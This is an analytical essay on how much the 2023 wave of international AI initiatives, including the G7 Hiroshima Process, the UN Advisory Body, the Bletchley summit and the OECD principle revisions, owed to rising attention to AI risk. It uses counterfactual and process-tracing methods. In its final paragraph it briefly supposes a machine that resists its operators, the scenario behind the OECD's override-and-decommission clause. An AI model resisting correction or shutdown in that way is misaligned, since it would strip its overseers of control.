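# How much of the 2023 wave of international AI initiatives came from the surge of attention to AI risk

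## The surge of 2023 and the initiatives in question

In 2023 the Group of Seven (G7) drew up a code of conduct for companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI), the Secretary-General of the United Nations (UN) appointed an advisory body of experts on AI, and the British government held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Three older international initiatives continued alongside these. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) had adopted AI principles in 2019, the Global Partnership on AI had run practical projects since 2020, and the Council of Europe was negotiating a treaty.

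All this activity followed the release of the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and the alarm of the months after it. The alarm plausibly caused some of the six initiatives, but the dates alone rule out much of its possible role in others.

Here, "risk surge" means the sharp rise in public and government attention to AI dangers between ChatGPT's release and the end of 2023. It grew because people saw for themselves what the new systems could do (the capability shock) and because scientists, executives and campaign groups published letters and statements about severe or extinction-level harm (the risk warnings).

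### From ChatGPT to the extinction statement

The American company OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022. ChatGPT is an example of generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. The technology behind it already existed. *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (HISTORY.com Editors, 2025) dates GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI language model, to 2020. But ChatGPT let anyone with a web browser try such a system. OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023.

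The first large public warning came eight days later in *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March 2023 from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. Kahn (2023) reported it on 29 March in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, and signatures later passed 31,000. The signatories called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, publicly and verifiably, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not act quickly. They also asked policymakers for new regulatory authorities, tracking of highly capable systems and of large pools of computing power, watermarks on synthetic content, audits, liability for harm, and public money for safety research. They did not ask for a treaty, a summit or an international body.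 The only intergovernmental text they cited was the OECD's principles, in a footnote, as legal precedent for requiring AI systems to be safe.

*'The Godfather of A.I.' just quit Google* (Prakash, 2023) reported on Monday 1 May 2023 that Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies systems like ChatGPT, had left Google. CNN's *AI pioneer quits Google to warn about the technology's 'dangers'* said he had left the week before, after working there part-time for a decade. His position was more mixed than the headlines suggested. In the interview reported in the BBC's *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google*, he said that chatbots might soon be more intelligent than people and that government had a responsibility to keep the technology from "going rogue". He also said that he was 75 and it was time to retire, that he did not think development should stop,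 and that China would take the lead if the United States paused.

Hinton was worried by what GPT-4 could already do and how fast such systems were improving. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with him, similarly cited an "unexpected acceleration" in AI systems as his reason for signing the pause letter. The risk warnings were therefore partly a product of the capability shock, and the two cannot always be separated.

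Politicians were involved by mid-May 2023. On 16 May Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, urged the US Congress to write new rules for AI. On 20 May the G7 leaders, meeting in Hiroshima, told their ministers to open discussions on generative AI before the end of the year. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ covered both in one report.

The starkest warning appeared on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Hinton, Bengio, and the heads of three leading AI laboratories, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Nobody from Meta's leadership signed. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said in the release that reducing the risk would take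 global action, and compared the task to international work on nuclear war. The statement came out ten days after the G7 leaders' decision in Hiroshima, so it cannot have prompted that decision, and eight days before the British government announced its summit on 7 June.

### How press coverage changed

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, measured one part of the surge, news coverage. They used Google to find articles about AI on 18 of the most visited English-language news sites without a paywall, including the BBC, CNN, Fox News and The Times of India. The articles were published from 31 May 2022 to 31 May 2023, six months either side of ChatGPT's release. Removing duplicates and irrelevant results left 5,846 articles, with 49,120 sentences that mention AI. A language-processing program then labelled each sentence with "semantic frames",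 which are standard types of situation. The frame for a warning, for example, has places for a speaker and a topic. The researchers counted frames before and after the release to see what kinds of situation journalists placed AI in.

The average number of articles a month rose from 132 to 842, a little over sixfold, although the abstract gives the increase as "tenfold". The share of articles with at least one danger-related frame also rose, from 37.7% to 44.8%. That works out to roughly 50 such articles a month before ChatGPT and about 377 after it. Nearly all of that increase comes from the growth in AI coverage as a whole, because danger was already a common theme in the summer of 2022 and its share grew by a factor of only about 1.2.

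The tone of the language about danger did shift. The warning frame's share of all frames roughly tripled. Two annotators also read 400 sentences containing danger-related frames, half from each period, and marked whether each sentence presented AI as the source of the danger or in another role, such as protection against it. The share presenting AI as the source rose from 35% to 64% for one annotator and from 31% to 67.5% for the other. Many of these sentences were about particular abuses such as fraud. The share about broad or unspecified threats from AI roughly doubled, from 13% to 28% for one annotator and from 16% to 30.5% for the other.

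Ryazanov and colleagues do not claim that their figures show ChatGPT caused the changes, and they note signs that Google favours recent articles, which would exaggerate the rise. They left out newspapers behind paywalls, which may matter more to officials than the free sites do. Their data end on 31 May 2023, one day after the extinction statement, so the data cover the capability shock, the pause letter and Hinton's resignation, but almost none of the reaction to the statement and none of the months in which governments prepared the autumn's announcements.

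### Who can produce what

The bodies behind the initiatives differ a great deal in what they are able to issue, and so in how fast they can move.

The OECD is a forum of 38 mostly wealthy countries, with a permanent staff in Paris, that compares policies and sets common standards. Its AI principles are a recommendation, formally titled the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). According to that text, the organisation can adopt decisions, which bind its members, and recommendations, which do not. A recommendation is a political commitment that members are expected to do their best to carry out.

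The Council of Europe, in Strasbourg, is a human rights organisation of 46 European states, separate from the European Union's similarly named institutions. It works mainly through treaties, such as the European Convention on Human Rights, which bind the states that ratify them. States outside Europe can often join its treaties. Its ministers also adopt non-binding recommendations.

The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union also takes part. It has no founding treaty or permanent secretariat. The country that holds the yearly presidency (Japan in 2023) sets the agenda. G7 leaders and ministers issue declarations and voluntary codes, which have no legal force.

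The UN Secretariat is the permanent staff of the United Nations, led since 2017 by Secretary-General António Guterres. It cannot bind states, which reserve that power for treaties and the Security Council. But the Secretary-General can appoint a panel of experts on his own authority and publish its report.

The other two initiatives are outside these four organisations. The Global Partnership on AI began as a group of 14 countries and the European Union that pay for expert projects on subjects such as data governance and the future of work. Its founding statement placed its secretariat at the OECD (Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, 2020). One government called the Bletchley summit, and a meeting of this kind can produce a declaration if the guests agree on one.

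Many governments belong to several of these bodies. The advisory body that Guterres appointed estimated in 2024 that only the seven members of the G7 had joined all seven of the most important AI governance initiatives, while a hundred states had joined none. Chesterman (2026), who was the body's principal researcher, repeats the figure in *Architecture Without an Architect*.

### Which dates fall before ChatGPT

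The table gives four dates for each initiative. The first official proposal is when a government or an organ of the institution first put forward the idea in recognisable form. The mandate is the decision that assigned the work, the launch is when the work or the body started, and the fourth date is that of the main result. Dates in bold are earlier than ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022.

| Initiative | First official proposal | Mandate | Launch | Main output | Place of ChatGPT's release |
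|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles | **May 2018** | **May 2018** | **September 2018** (experts start meeting) | **22 May 2019** | After all four dates |
| Global Partnership on AI | **7 June 2018** | **6 December 2018** | **15 June 2020** | **From December 2020** (yearly summits and project reports, no single text) | After all four dates |
| Council of Europe Framework Convention | **September 2019** (feasibility committee) | **January 2022** (negotiating committee) | **April 2022** (first session) | 17 May 2024 | Between launch and output |
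| UN Advisory Body | **June 2020** | July 2023 | 26 October 2023 | September 2024 (final report) | Between proposal and mandate |
| G7 Hiroshima Process | 30 April 2023 (ministers' meeting) | 20 May 2023 | May 2023 | 30 October 2023 | Before all four dates |
| Bletchley summit | 7 June 2023 | 7 June 2023 | 1 November 2023 | 1 November 2023 (declaration) | Before all four dates |

Some of these entries involve a choice of first date. The OECD had worked on AI since 2016, but its digital policy committee first agreed to prepare principles in May 2018. For the Global Partnership, the first date is that of the Government of Canada's *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), in which the two governments called for an international study group on AI, a narrower body than the partnership they eventually founded.

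The G7's ministers discussed AI governance at their meeting of 29 and 30 April 2023. In a statement of 7 September, the ministers said their latest decisions built on those talks and on the work of the Hiroshima Process (G7, 2023). The table lists the April meeting as the first proposal because it is the nearest forerunner, but the leaders gave the formal instruction to set up the process on 20 May. The leaders published the guiding principles and the code of conduct on 30 October, and the ministers endorsed the wider policy framework around them on 1 December.

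The Bletchley row is the most open to dispute. The table starts with the government's own announcement of the 2023 summit, but a committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British parliament, had proposed a global summit on the ethical use of AI in April 2018, to be held in London by the end of 2019. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) presents the 2023 summit as the delayed result of that proposal. The table leaves the proposal out because a parliamentary committee cannot commit the government, and because the proposed summit was about ethics, with no special concern for the most capable models.

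### Eight days in autumn

On 26 October 2023 Guterres launched the UN Advisory Body. On 30 October the G7 leaders released their principles and code, and on 1 and 2 November governments met at Bletchley Park and issued a declaration. The UN had been considering an advisory body since 2020, while the table has no date before April 2023 for either the G7's Hiroshima Process or the British summit. The three results may therefore not share a single cause, even though they came within eight days of each other and less than a year after ChatGPT.

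The dates may also be close because officials knew one another's schedules. The G7 (2023) leaders, including the United Kingdom's, said in their statement of 30 October that they looked forward to the British summit two days later. Their ministers had until the end of the year to finish the discussions on generative AI, so publishing the code before Bletchley was a choice. A fixed summit date also gives every other government preparing an AI announcement a reason to make it that week. This could explain why the dates cluster even if the three initiatives had quite separate origins, but not why there was a summit in the first place.

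The surge could also affect initiatives that began before it. On 8 November 2023, six days after the Bletchley summit ended, the OECD Council changed the definition of an AI system in its 2019 principles, partly to make clear that they covered generative AI.

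## What it means to credit the surge with an initiative

The surge cannot have caused the OECD's AI principles of 2019, but it may well have caused the amendment of November 2023. A claim that the surge caused the OECD's work on AI is therefore ambiguous, as are similar claims about most of the other initiatives. Such claims have to be more specific before anyone can test them.

Counterfactual attribution means crediting a cause with the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Höfler (2005), in *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*, traces the idea to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume and explains why the comparison needs a definite alternative. For example, comparing a drug with a placebo measures a different effect from comparing it with an older drug. The result also depends on how the cause is supposed to have been removed. Höfler's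 example is a lifelong heavy smoker who died of lung cancer at 54. If he had avoided the cancer by never smoking, he would also have had a lower risk of heart disease and might have lived much longer. If chemotherapy had cured the cancer, his other risks would have remained and he might have gained little.

There are likewise several ways to imagine 2023 without the surge. If OpenAI had held ChatGPT back, another company might have released a similar chatbot some months later and drawn much the same reaction. If nobody had published the open letters, GPT-4 would still have startled people. Isolating the effect of attention to risk requires a comparison with a 2023 that had neither the shock of the new systems nor the warnings. In that year, the laboratories keep improving their systems, governments hold the same summits and elections, and concern about AI grows no faster than it did before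 November 2022. This scenario is slightly artificial, because it is hard to see how such systems could have stayed out of public view for long.

### Five questions about each initiative

The surge could have made a difference to an initiative in five respects:

- Would the initiative have existed at all?
- When would it have started and finished?
- What would its text or its task have been?
- At what political rank would governments have handled it: officials, ministers or heads of government?
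- Which governments would have taken part?

The answers can differ for a single initiative. The idea for the UN Advisory Body dates from 2020, so the surge could have determined when the body was created but not whether it would exist. In the G7, heads of government ordered work on generative AI that their ministers might otherwise have started alone, so the surge may have raised the level at which the work began. Both the United States and China supported the Bletchley declaration. Even if some summit would have taken place in a quieter year, it might not have brought the two together on this subject.

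Epidemiologists have precise terms for separating whether something happens from when it happens. In *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective*, Gatto and Campbell (2010) distinguish two kinds of patient who fell ill after an exposure. Without the exposure, an "etiologic case" would not have fallen ill when they did, and an "excess case" would not have fallen ill at all before the study ended. Every excess case is also an etiologic case, but some etiologic cases would have fallen ill later from another cause.

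The same holds for international bodies. If the surge brought forward a panel that the UN would otherwise have appointed in 2026, it made a real difference, but it does not explain why the UN has a panel. A claim about whether a body would have existed "at all" needs a cut-off date, because governments may try almost any idea for an international body given enough decades.

### Four categories

How far an initiative had got by 30 November 2022 limits what the surge could have done to it.

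| Category | Meaning | What the surge could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Under way | It had a mandate, staff and a timetable before ChatGPT | Finishing date, content, rank and members, but not existence |
| Proposed earlier | Someone had announced or recommended it before ChatGPT, but nobody had set it up | All five, though an old proposal makes it likelier that the initiative would have come anyway |
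| Newly launched | It had no mandate or official plan before ChatGPT | All five |
| Redirected | It was an existing process, and its content, pace or rank changed because of the surge | Content, pace or rank, by definition |

The first three rows depend only on dates, and each initiative fits only one of them. "Redirected" is a causal judgment that requires more evidence than dates, and it can apply to an initiative that also fits one of those rows. For example, a treaty negotiation can be under way in November 2022 and redirected in 2023. A proposal from 2020 can also be redirected, if officials had kept working on it and the surge then changed the proposed body's task. The category also depends on what one counts as the initiative. The Hiroshima Process was newly launched, but if one counts the G7's whole run of AI discussions as the initiative, the same events could be described as the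 redirection of an old process.

An initiative can be new even if the surge played no part in its launch. Every G7 presidency has to put something on the agenda, and a host government in 2023 might have chosen AI even without the surge.

*Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski 2025) instead sorts the same initiatives by whether they belong to an existing framework or a new one, and by whether membership is open to further governments. It counts a forum as new if governments created it for AI, in whatever year. The new group therefore includes the Global Partnership on AI, although it started more than two years before ChatGPT, along with the series of summits that began at Bletchley Park. The paper places the Hiroshima Process under existing frameworks, although the leaders ordered it in May 2023, together with the OECD's recommendation and the Council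 of Europe's convention.

This makes sense for Natorski's purpose, which is to see how cooperation among states adapted to AI. He points out that G7 ministers had discussed AI since 2016, under an earlier Japanese presidency. Ulnicane, in *Governance fix?*, also correctly counts the Hiroshima Process among the first international initiatives dedicated to generative AI. For counterfactual attribution, "newly launched" is the better description because the date of the mandate matters more than the age of the forum. The forum's age still matters somewhat, because governments that already meet every year and have AI on their agenda can start a new process with little effort. That makes it more likely that they would have started one without the surge.

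### A formula for existence

There is a standard formula for the first of the five questions. Let p1 be the chance that an initiative comes about with the surge, and p0 the chance that it comes about without it. Given that both the surge and the initiative did happen, the probability that the initiative would not have happened without the surge is

1 − p0/p1

Tian and Pearl (2013) call this quantity the probability of necessity in *Probabilities of Causation*. *DADA* (2015) explains that climate scientists use the same formula, which they call the "fraction of attributable risk", to estimate how much of the likelihood of a heatwave is due to human influence.

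An invented example shows where the formula comes from. Suppose an initiative had a 0.95 chance of appearing with the surge and a 0.30 chance without it. If 2023 ran a thousand times with the surge, the initiative would appear in 950 runs. If the surge were removed from those same thousand runs, it would appear in 300. Assuming the surge never prevents an initiative, all 300 of these runs are among the 950, and in the other 650 the initiative depends on the surge. The real 2023 corresponds to one of the 950, but nobody can tell which, so the probability that the initiative depended on the surge is 650 divided by 950, or about 68%.

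In a second invented example, p0 is 0.85 and p1 is 0.90, so the surge accounts for 50 of 900 runs, or about 6%. Both initiatives were very likely once the surge had happened, and both appeared, so an observer who saw only the outcome could not tell the two cases apart. The examples differ only in p0, the probability in a hypothetical year without the surge.

The calculation rests on two assumptions, which Tian and Pearl complain that people rarely state. One is that the surge never prevented an initiative that would otherwise have come about (they call this monotonicity, or "no prevention"). This could be false, because a sudden alarm might pull staff away from a modest project, or make governments quarrel over principles they would have approved if nobody had been paying attention. Without this assumption, the formula gives only a minimum. By Tian and Pearl's bounds, the answer could then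 lie between 68% and 74% in the first invented example, and between 6% and 17% in the second.

The other assumption is that nothing else drove both the surge and the initiative. This matters in practice because the obvious way to estimate p0 is to look at how often governments started such initiatives in the quiet years before ChatGPT, when AI systems were weaker. If steady improvement in AI was pushing officials towards action independently of public alarm, 2023 would have produced more initiatives than 2019 even without the surge. An estimate based on 2019 would then set p0 too low and give the surge too much credit.

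There is also a dispute about what the chances represent. The thousand runs above treat each run as fixed in advance by hidden circumstances, such as the mood of a particular minister. Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, show that if the remaining variation is pure luck instead, the probability of necessity is 1 − p0. That gives 70% in the first invented example, close to the standard answer, and 15% in the second, more than double the standard answer. Low figures from the standard formula can therefore change by a large factor, though they stay low.

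Climate scientists estimate p0 and p1 by running a simulated climate with and without human emissions. Nobody can simulate diplomacy this way, so both numbers are judgements for the events of 2023. The formula is still useful because using it requires anyone who credits the surge to state how likely the initiative was without it. If the surge more than doubled the initiative's chance, it was probably necessary. *Bounding the Probability of Causation in Mediation Analysis* (2014) reports that civil courts often use this rule to decide whether an exposure made someone ill, but warns that a ratio below two does not prove the exposure was probably harmless.

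### What the formula misses

The formula applies to events that either happen or do not, and a document's content is hard to describe that way. *Probabilities of causation of climate changes* (Hannart and Naveau, 2017) shows how much the result depends on how the event is defined. If "global warming" means any upward trend in temperature, it would quite often occur without human influence, and the probability that human influence was necessary is only moderate. If it means a trend at least as steep as the observed one, it would almost never occur naturally, and that probability is close to one.

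The G7's code of conduct can be described in the same two ways. "An international statement about AI" was likely to appear in 2023 whatever the public mood, but "a code of conduct for companies developing the most advanced systems, issued by heads of government before November" was much less likely. Both descriptions are true, and a writer can raise or lower the surge's share by choosing between them, so a fair estimate has to settle on one first. It is usually clearer to use the broad description when asking whether the initiative would have existed without the surge, and to examine the surge's effect on content separately by comparing drafts.

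Höfler also notes that the usual fraction understates causation whenever a cause brings an outcome forward, because it leaves out people who would have fallen ill later anyway. He adds that courts accept an exposure as a cause if the harm would otherwise have come later. With the surge, the second invented initiative has a 0.90 chance of appearing, and we can assume it appears in 2023 or not at all. If its chance without the surge was 0.85 by the end of 2026 but only 0.20 by the end of 2023, the surge gets about 6% of the credit for its existence by 2026 and about 78% for its existence by 2023. Quoting only the first figure would suggest that the surge hardly mattered, although it probably brought the initiative forward by years.

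### Process tracing

Political scientists who study single events usually look for evidence that the cause was at work instead of estimating probabilities. Process tracing means testing a causal claim about one case by checking for evidence that the steps it implies happened, and in the right order. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier 2011) sets out four tests, two of which matter most here.

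A hoop test looks for evidence that must exist if a claim is true. Collier illustrates it with the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which someone has killed a racehorse trainer. One suspect, Simpson, carried a possible murder weapon. Holmes could have ruled him out if he had carried none, but carrying one does not prove him guilty. For the initiatives of 2023, the most useful hoop test is the order of events. A warning cannot have prompted a decision that governments had already taken, so the extinction statement cannot have prompted the G7 leaders' earlier decision in Hiroshima. Another hoop test applies to any claim that the surge redirected a text, which fails if the drafts from before and after November 2022 do not differ.

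A smoking-gun test looks for evidence that would be hard to explain if the claim were false. In the story, someone drugged the stable boy's supper, curried mutton that the maid had brought from the trainer's house, so the plot must have begun in that household. An equivalent for 2023 would be an internal paper in which officials recommend a summit and give the open letters as their reason. Failing to find such a paper would prove little, because officials often don't write down their reasons and governments keep many papers secret for decades.

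An article in *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research* (2014) notes that these tests draw informally on Bayesian logic, the rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence. The weight of a piece of evidence depends on how much more likely it is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a certain sequence of dates has a 95% chance of being found if the surge caused an initiative and a 60% chance if it did not. Finding that sequence multiplies the odds in favour of the surge by only about 1.6, while finding a different one divides them by eight, which makes this a hoop test. Suppose instead that a frank internal memo has a 20% chance of being found if the surge was the cause and a 1% chance if it was not. Finding the memo multiplies the odds by 20, and failing to find it lowers them by about a fifth.

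Researchers can disagree about which kind of test they are looking at. Collier points out that one may treat Simpson's timidity as ruling him out of a savage murder, or only as a slight reason to doubt his guilt, depending on what one assumes about timid men. Public speeches are also hard to classify. A minister in 2023 had good reason to mention ChatGPT when announcing any AI policy, even one that officials had been planning for years, so such a mention is weak evidence that the surge prompted the policy. Testimony also needs discounting, because campaigners have an interest in saying that their letter moved governments, and officials have an interest in saying that they saw the problem coming.

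Process tracing and the formula can support each other. *Bounding the Probability of Causation in Mediation Analysis* derives new limits on the probability of causation for when researchers can also observe an intermediate step between cause and outcome. Briefings, drafts and invitations are such steps.

### Old ideas and policy windows

People who doubt the surge's importance often point out that an initiative's central idea was years old. Whether that counts against the surge depends on how old ideas become policy. The best-known account is the political scientist John Kingdon's theory, which *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026) reviews. Kingdon described three streams that run through a political system more or less independently. In the first, people come to see some condition as a problem. In the second, experts develop proposals, often long before anyone in power wants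 them. The third is politics itself, including elections, lobbying and changes in public mood. Occasionally the streams meet in a brief "policy window", when a proposal developed earlier can be adopted.

On this account, "the idea was old" and "the surge caused it" can both be true. The old idea supplies the proposal, and the surge supplies the sense of a problem and the political will. If the proposal would not have been adopted without the surge, and the surge would have produced no initiative without a ready proposal, then both were necessary. Each may deserve nearly all the credit by the formula, since the probabilities of necessity for different causes do not have to add up to 100%. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) recommends preparing for such a combination by drafting "off-the-shelf" AI treaties that governments could adopt quickly after a crisis.

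Several writers apply the idea to 2023. *Why and How is the Power of Big Tech Increasing* (Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh, 2024) treats the launch of ChatGPT as a "focusing event", Kingdon's term for an event that pushes an issue up the agenda. *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (Leicht, 2024) says that organisations worried about the most capable models saw a policy window opening and worked hard to use it, but that by late 2024 the window was starting to look too small for their ambitions.

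Signé, however, cites research by Thomas Birkland that dramatic "focusing events" do not open policy windows automatically. Much depends on whether organised groups are ready to act and whether the causes of the harm are clear. He also reports a study of the US Congress by Daniel Schiff, which found that public attention to AI on social media led legislators' attention only when the public was discussing economic effects. Discussion of ethics had no such influence. The G7 may differ from Congress, but the result is a reason not to assume that governments took up whatever alarmed the public most.

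Later theorists split the window into an "agenda window", in which a problem and a proposal come up for consideration, and a "decision window", in which the proposal is adopted after bargaining where vetoes and party numbers matter. The surge could have opened the agenda window for an initiative but had little to do with the decision window, in which case it would explain why governments negotiated but not what they agreed.

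The record before November 2022 helps show whether a proposal needed the surge to advance. A proposal that already had a budget, a chairman and a date for its next meeting was advancing without it. If a proposal had made no progress for two years and then advanced within weeks of the surge, the natural explanation is that the surge opened a policy window.

### Overdetermination

Sometimes an event has several causes, each of which would have been enough alone. Gatto and Campbell quote the philosopher David Lewis, who called two events redundant causes of a third if either alone would have produced it and it would not have occurred without at least one of them. In the strict form, overdetermination, both causes produce the event at the same time. In a related form, pre-emption, one cause produces the event before the other would have.

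The formula fails when causes are redundant. Suppose a government would have called an AI summit because the surge alarmed it, and would equally have called one to show off its standing in technology. Removing the surge alone leaves the summit in place, so p0 equals p1 and the surge is credited with nothing. The same is true of the wish for prestige, so the summit has no cause under the formula. Gatto and Campbell warn that redundancy can make a true cause of disease look harmless, and that it becomes more frequent as the other causes become more common. Governments had plenty of other reasons to act in 2023. For example, the European Commission had proposed an AI law two years earlier, and other governments had reason to want their own rules in place before it passed.

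When several causes could each have produced an initiative, one can first imagine removing them all together. If the initiative would disappear, they jointly deserve the credit. Process tracing can then help identify which cause actually produced it. If officials were already booking the venue for prestige when the alarm began, the alarm did not produce the initiative, even though it would have been enough on its own.

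### Telling the capability shock from the risk warnings

The two parts of the surge, the capability shock and the risk warnings, may be redundant in this way. If either alone would have led a government to act, then neither was necessary, although the surge as a whole was. Where they were not redundant, evidence from a single case could separate their effects. Dates can help, because the pause letter of 22 March 2023 cannot have influenced decisions made before it. The subject of the first drafts is also evidence, since a focus on disinformation, copyright and fraud suggests that officials were reacting to chatbots they had tried, while a focus on loss of control or mass casualties suggests that they had listened to the warnings. Records of whom officials met and what they commissioned afterwards would be better evidence. The wording of a final text is weaker evidence, because negotiators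 add and remove risks to reach agreement.

Published accounts of 2023 emphasise different causes. Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, finds that the British government changed its approach to AI in response to a perceived crisis and to talk of a threat to humanity, which gives weight to the warnings as a cause. *Frontier AI power and the public interest*, from the European University Institute, presents the British summit and the Hiroshima Process as responses to the rapid industrialisation of generative AI, which is closer to an explanation based on the capability shock.

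*Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) provides rare quantitative evidence, though only from Sweden. Three of the researchers read 74 opinion articles about AI, published in Swedish newspapers up to October 2023, and marked each as concerned with short-term risks, long-term or existential risks, or neither. After ChatGPT's release, articles about short-term risks increased sharply and those about long-term risks only modestly. Academics wrote most of the long-term articles and politicians wrote none, so Swedish politicians were apparently not repeating the extinction warnings in the opinion pages. They may still have taken the warnings more seriously in private.

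## Under way before ChatGPT: the OECD AI Principles and the Global Partnership on AI

The OECD's AI principles and the Global Partnership on AI both predate ChatGPT, so the surge of attention to AI risk could have changed them but did not start them. After ChatGPT's release, the OECD revised its principles in November 2023 and May 2024, and the Global Partnership merged with the OECD's own AI work in July 2024.

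### How the OECD wrote its principles

The OECD got the idea of international rules for AI partly from the G7. Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024) traces the idea to a 2016 meeting of G7 technology ministers in Takamatsu, Japan. In May 2018 the OECD's digital policy committee agreed to form a group of experts, which grew to more than 50 members from governments, companies, trade unions, universities and civil society. Its chairman was Wonki Min, a South Korean vice-minister who also chaired the committee, according to the OECD's list of members. The group met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The committee then turned the group's conclusions into a draft, approved it in March and sent it to ministers, who adopted it on 22 May 2019.

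AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) lists the signatories as the 36 countries then in the OECD, plus Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. The United States was the surprising signatory, because President Donald Trump's administration rarely joined international agreements, but American officials had helped write the principles. Michael Kratsios, Trump's deputy assistant for technology policy, said so in Paris the day before the adoption, in a speech that the White House released. He added that the OECD worked best when it did research and brought different parties together, and that research should come before "suggesting regulatory action". Next TV's *Trump Administration Backs International AI Stewardship Principles* noted that the principles fitted the American AI Initiative, which Trump had announced that February.

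The text suits those preferences. It is not binding, and its first recommendation to governments is to invest in research. It also recommends that they adapt their rules "to encourage innovation and competition", and it limits several duties to what is "appropriate to the context". Pressman and Lashinsky (2019), in *Trump's Smart Move on Artificial Intelligence*, called the principles "mostly fluffy stuff", which may help explain why so many governments could accept them. It is hard to tell which phrases the Americans asked for and which the other governments wanted anyway.

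The OECD AI Principles include five principles for people and organisations that develop or use AI. AI should benefit people and the planet. It should respect human rights and democratic values. People should know when they are dealing with an AI system and be able to challenge its decisions. Systems should be robust, secure and safe throughout their life cycle, and those who build and run them should be accountable. Five further recommendations are that governments should fund research, provide data and infrastructure, create suitable rules, prepare workers and cooperate internationally.

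In June 2019 the G20, which includes China and Russia, welcomed AI principles taken from the OECD's. By December 2023 the OECD's text had 46 adherents. In a report to its Council, the OECD (2024) counted 41 of them with a national AI strategy, whereas only a few countries had one in 2017. Many would have written a strategy without the principles, though Italy, Lithuania, South Korea and Türkiye told the OECD that their strategies drew on the principles. Governments complained mainly that such general principles were hard to put into practice.

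The OECD was also expanding its AI work before ChatGPT. According to its timeline, the OECD opened an online observatory of AI policies and a network of experts in 2020, published a scheme for classifying AI systems in February 2022, and set up a permanent working party on AI governance the following month. Some later revision of the principles was therefore likely even without the surge of attention to AI risk in 2023.

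### The new definition of November 2023

The first revision changed only the definition of an AI system. The 2019 version covered machines that make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" for objectives set by humans. The new version adds "content" to the outputs, to cover generative AI. It also allows for "explicit or implicit objectives", replaces "real" environments with "physical" ones, and adds that some systems keep changing after release.

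The 2019 text did not schedule this change. The OECD's background note refers to "a window of opportunity" in 2023 but does not explain what opened it. The most likely explanation is lawmaking elsewhere. The committee approved the new definition on 16 October and the Council adopted it on 8 November. One month later, European Union negotiators reached political agreement on the AI Act (Christodorescu, Craven and colleagues, 2024, *Securing the Future of GenAI*). Both the act and the Council of Europe's treaty use the new OECD definition. The European Commission had proposed the act in 2021 and the treaty talks had begun in 2022, so if the OECD wanted its wording in both, it had reason to settle it by late 2023 even without the surge in attention to AI risk.

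Even the OECD's addition of the word "content" is weaker evidence of ChatGPT's influence than it looks, because the Commission's 2021 proposal already listed content among the outputs of an AI system. ChatGPT probably made the addition seem more urgent, but the OECD could have borrowed the word from the proposal even if ChatGPT had not been released.

### A scheduled report and an optional revision

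The second revision came on 3 May 2024, and a deadline set in 2019, before the surge of attention to AI risk, largely explains its timing. When the Council adopted the principles, it told the digital policy committee to report on them "no later than five years following its adoption", which meant by 22 May 2024. The committee's report is dated 24 April, and ministers considered it at their annual meeting on 2 and 3 May.

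However, the clause required only a report. The OECD concluded in it that the recommendation "continues to be fit for purpose overall", so ministers could have left the text alone. The committee instead proposed changes to most of the principles. The main ones, with the OECD's reasons, were these:

| Subject | 2019 text | 2024 text | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping a system | No specific provision | Systems can be "overridden, repaired, and/or decommissioned safely as needed" | Debate about humans losing control of AI |
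| False information | Not mentioned in the principles | "addressing misinformation and disinformation amplified by AI" | Generative AI |
| Human control | "capacity for human determination" | "capacity for human agency and oversight", including against misuse | More sophisticated systems and new ways to misuse them |
| Risks to manage | "privacy, digital security, safety and bias" | Adds "labour and intellectual property rights", among others | Generative AI, for intellectual property |
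| Environment | "protecting natural environments" | Adds "environmental sustainability" | Growing importance since 2019 |
| Tracing decisions and managing risk | Under safety | Under accountability | The OECD's own work on accountability |

The surge had little to do with the last two changes, and a routine review might well have produced them. Such a review might well also have produced a simpler description of an AI system's life cycle, which the OECD had already used in its 2022 classification scheme. The changes on false information and intellectual property are easier to connect with the surge. Governments had worried about both issues before ChatGPT, but the OECD said it added them because of generative AI.

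The provision on stopping a system is the strongest evidence of redirection. The OECD proposed it "in light of discussions on potential risk of humans losing control", and noted that this had been a key topic at the Bletchley summit. This evidence is nearly conclusive, because officials recorded their reason in a working document for governments before the change was made. The press statement in which Mathias Cormann, the OECD's secretary-general, linked the new text to "general-purpose and generative AI" is much weaker evidence, since almost anyone announcing an AI policy in 2024 would have done the same.

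However, the surge influenced this provision through the Bletchley summit, so it deserves credit for the provision only to the extent that it deserves credit for the summit. The final wording is also broad enough to cover any system that might cause "undue harm" or show "undesired behaviour", which includes a faulty hiring program as well as a machine that resists its operators.

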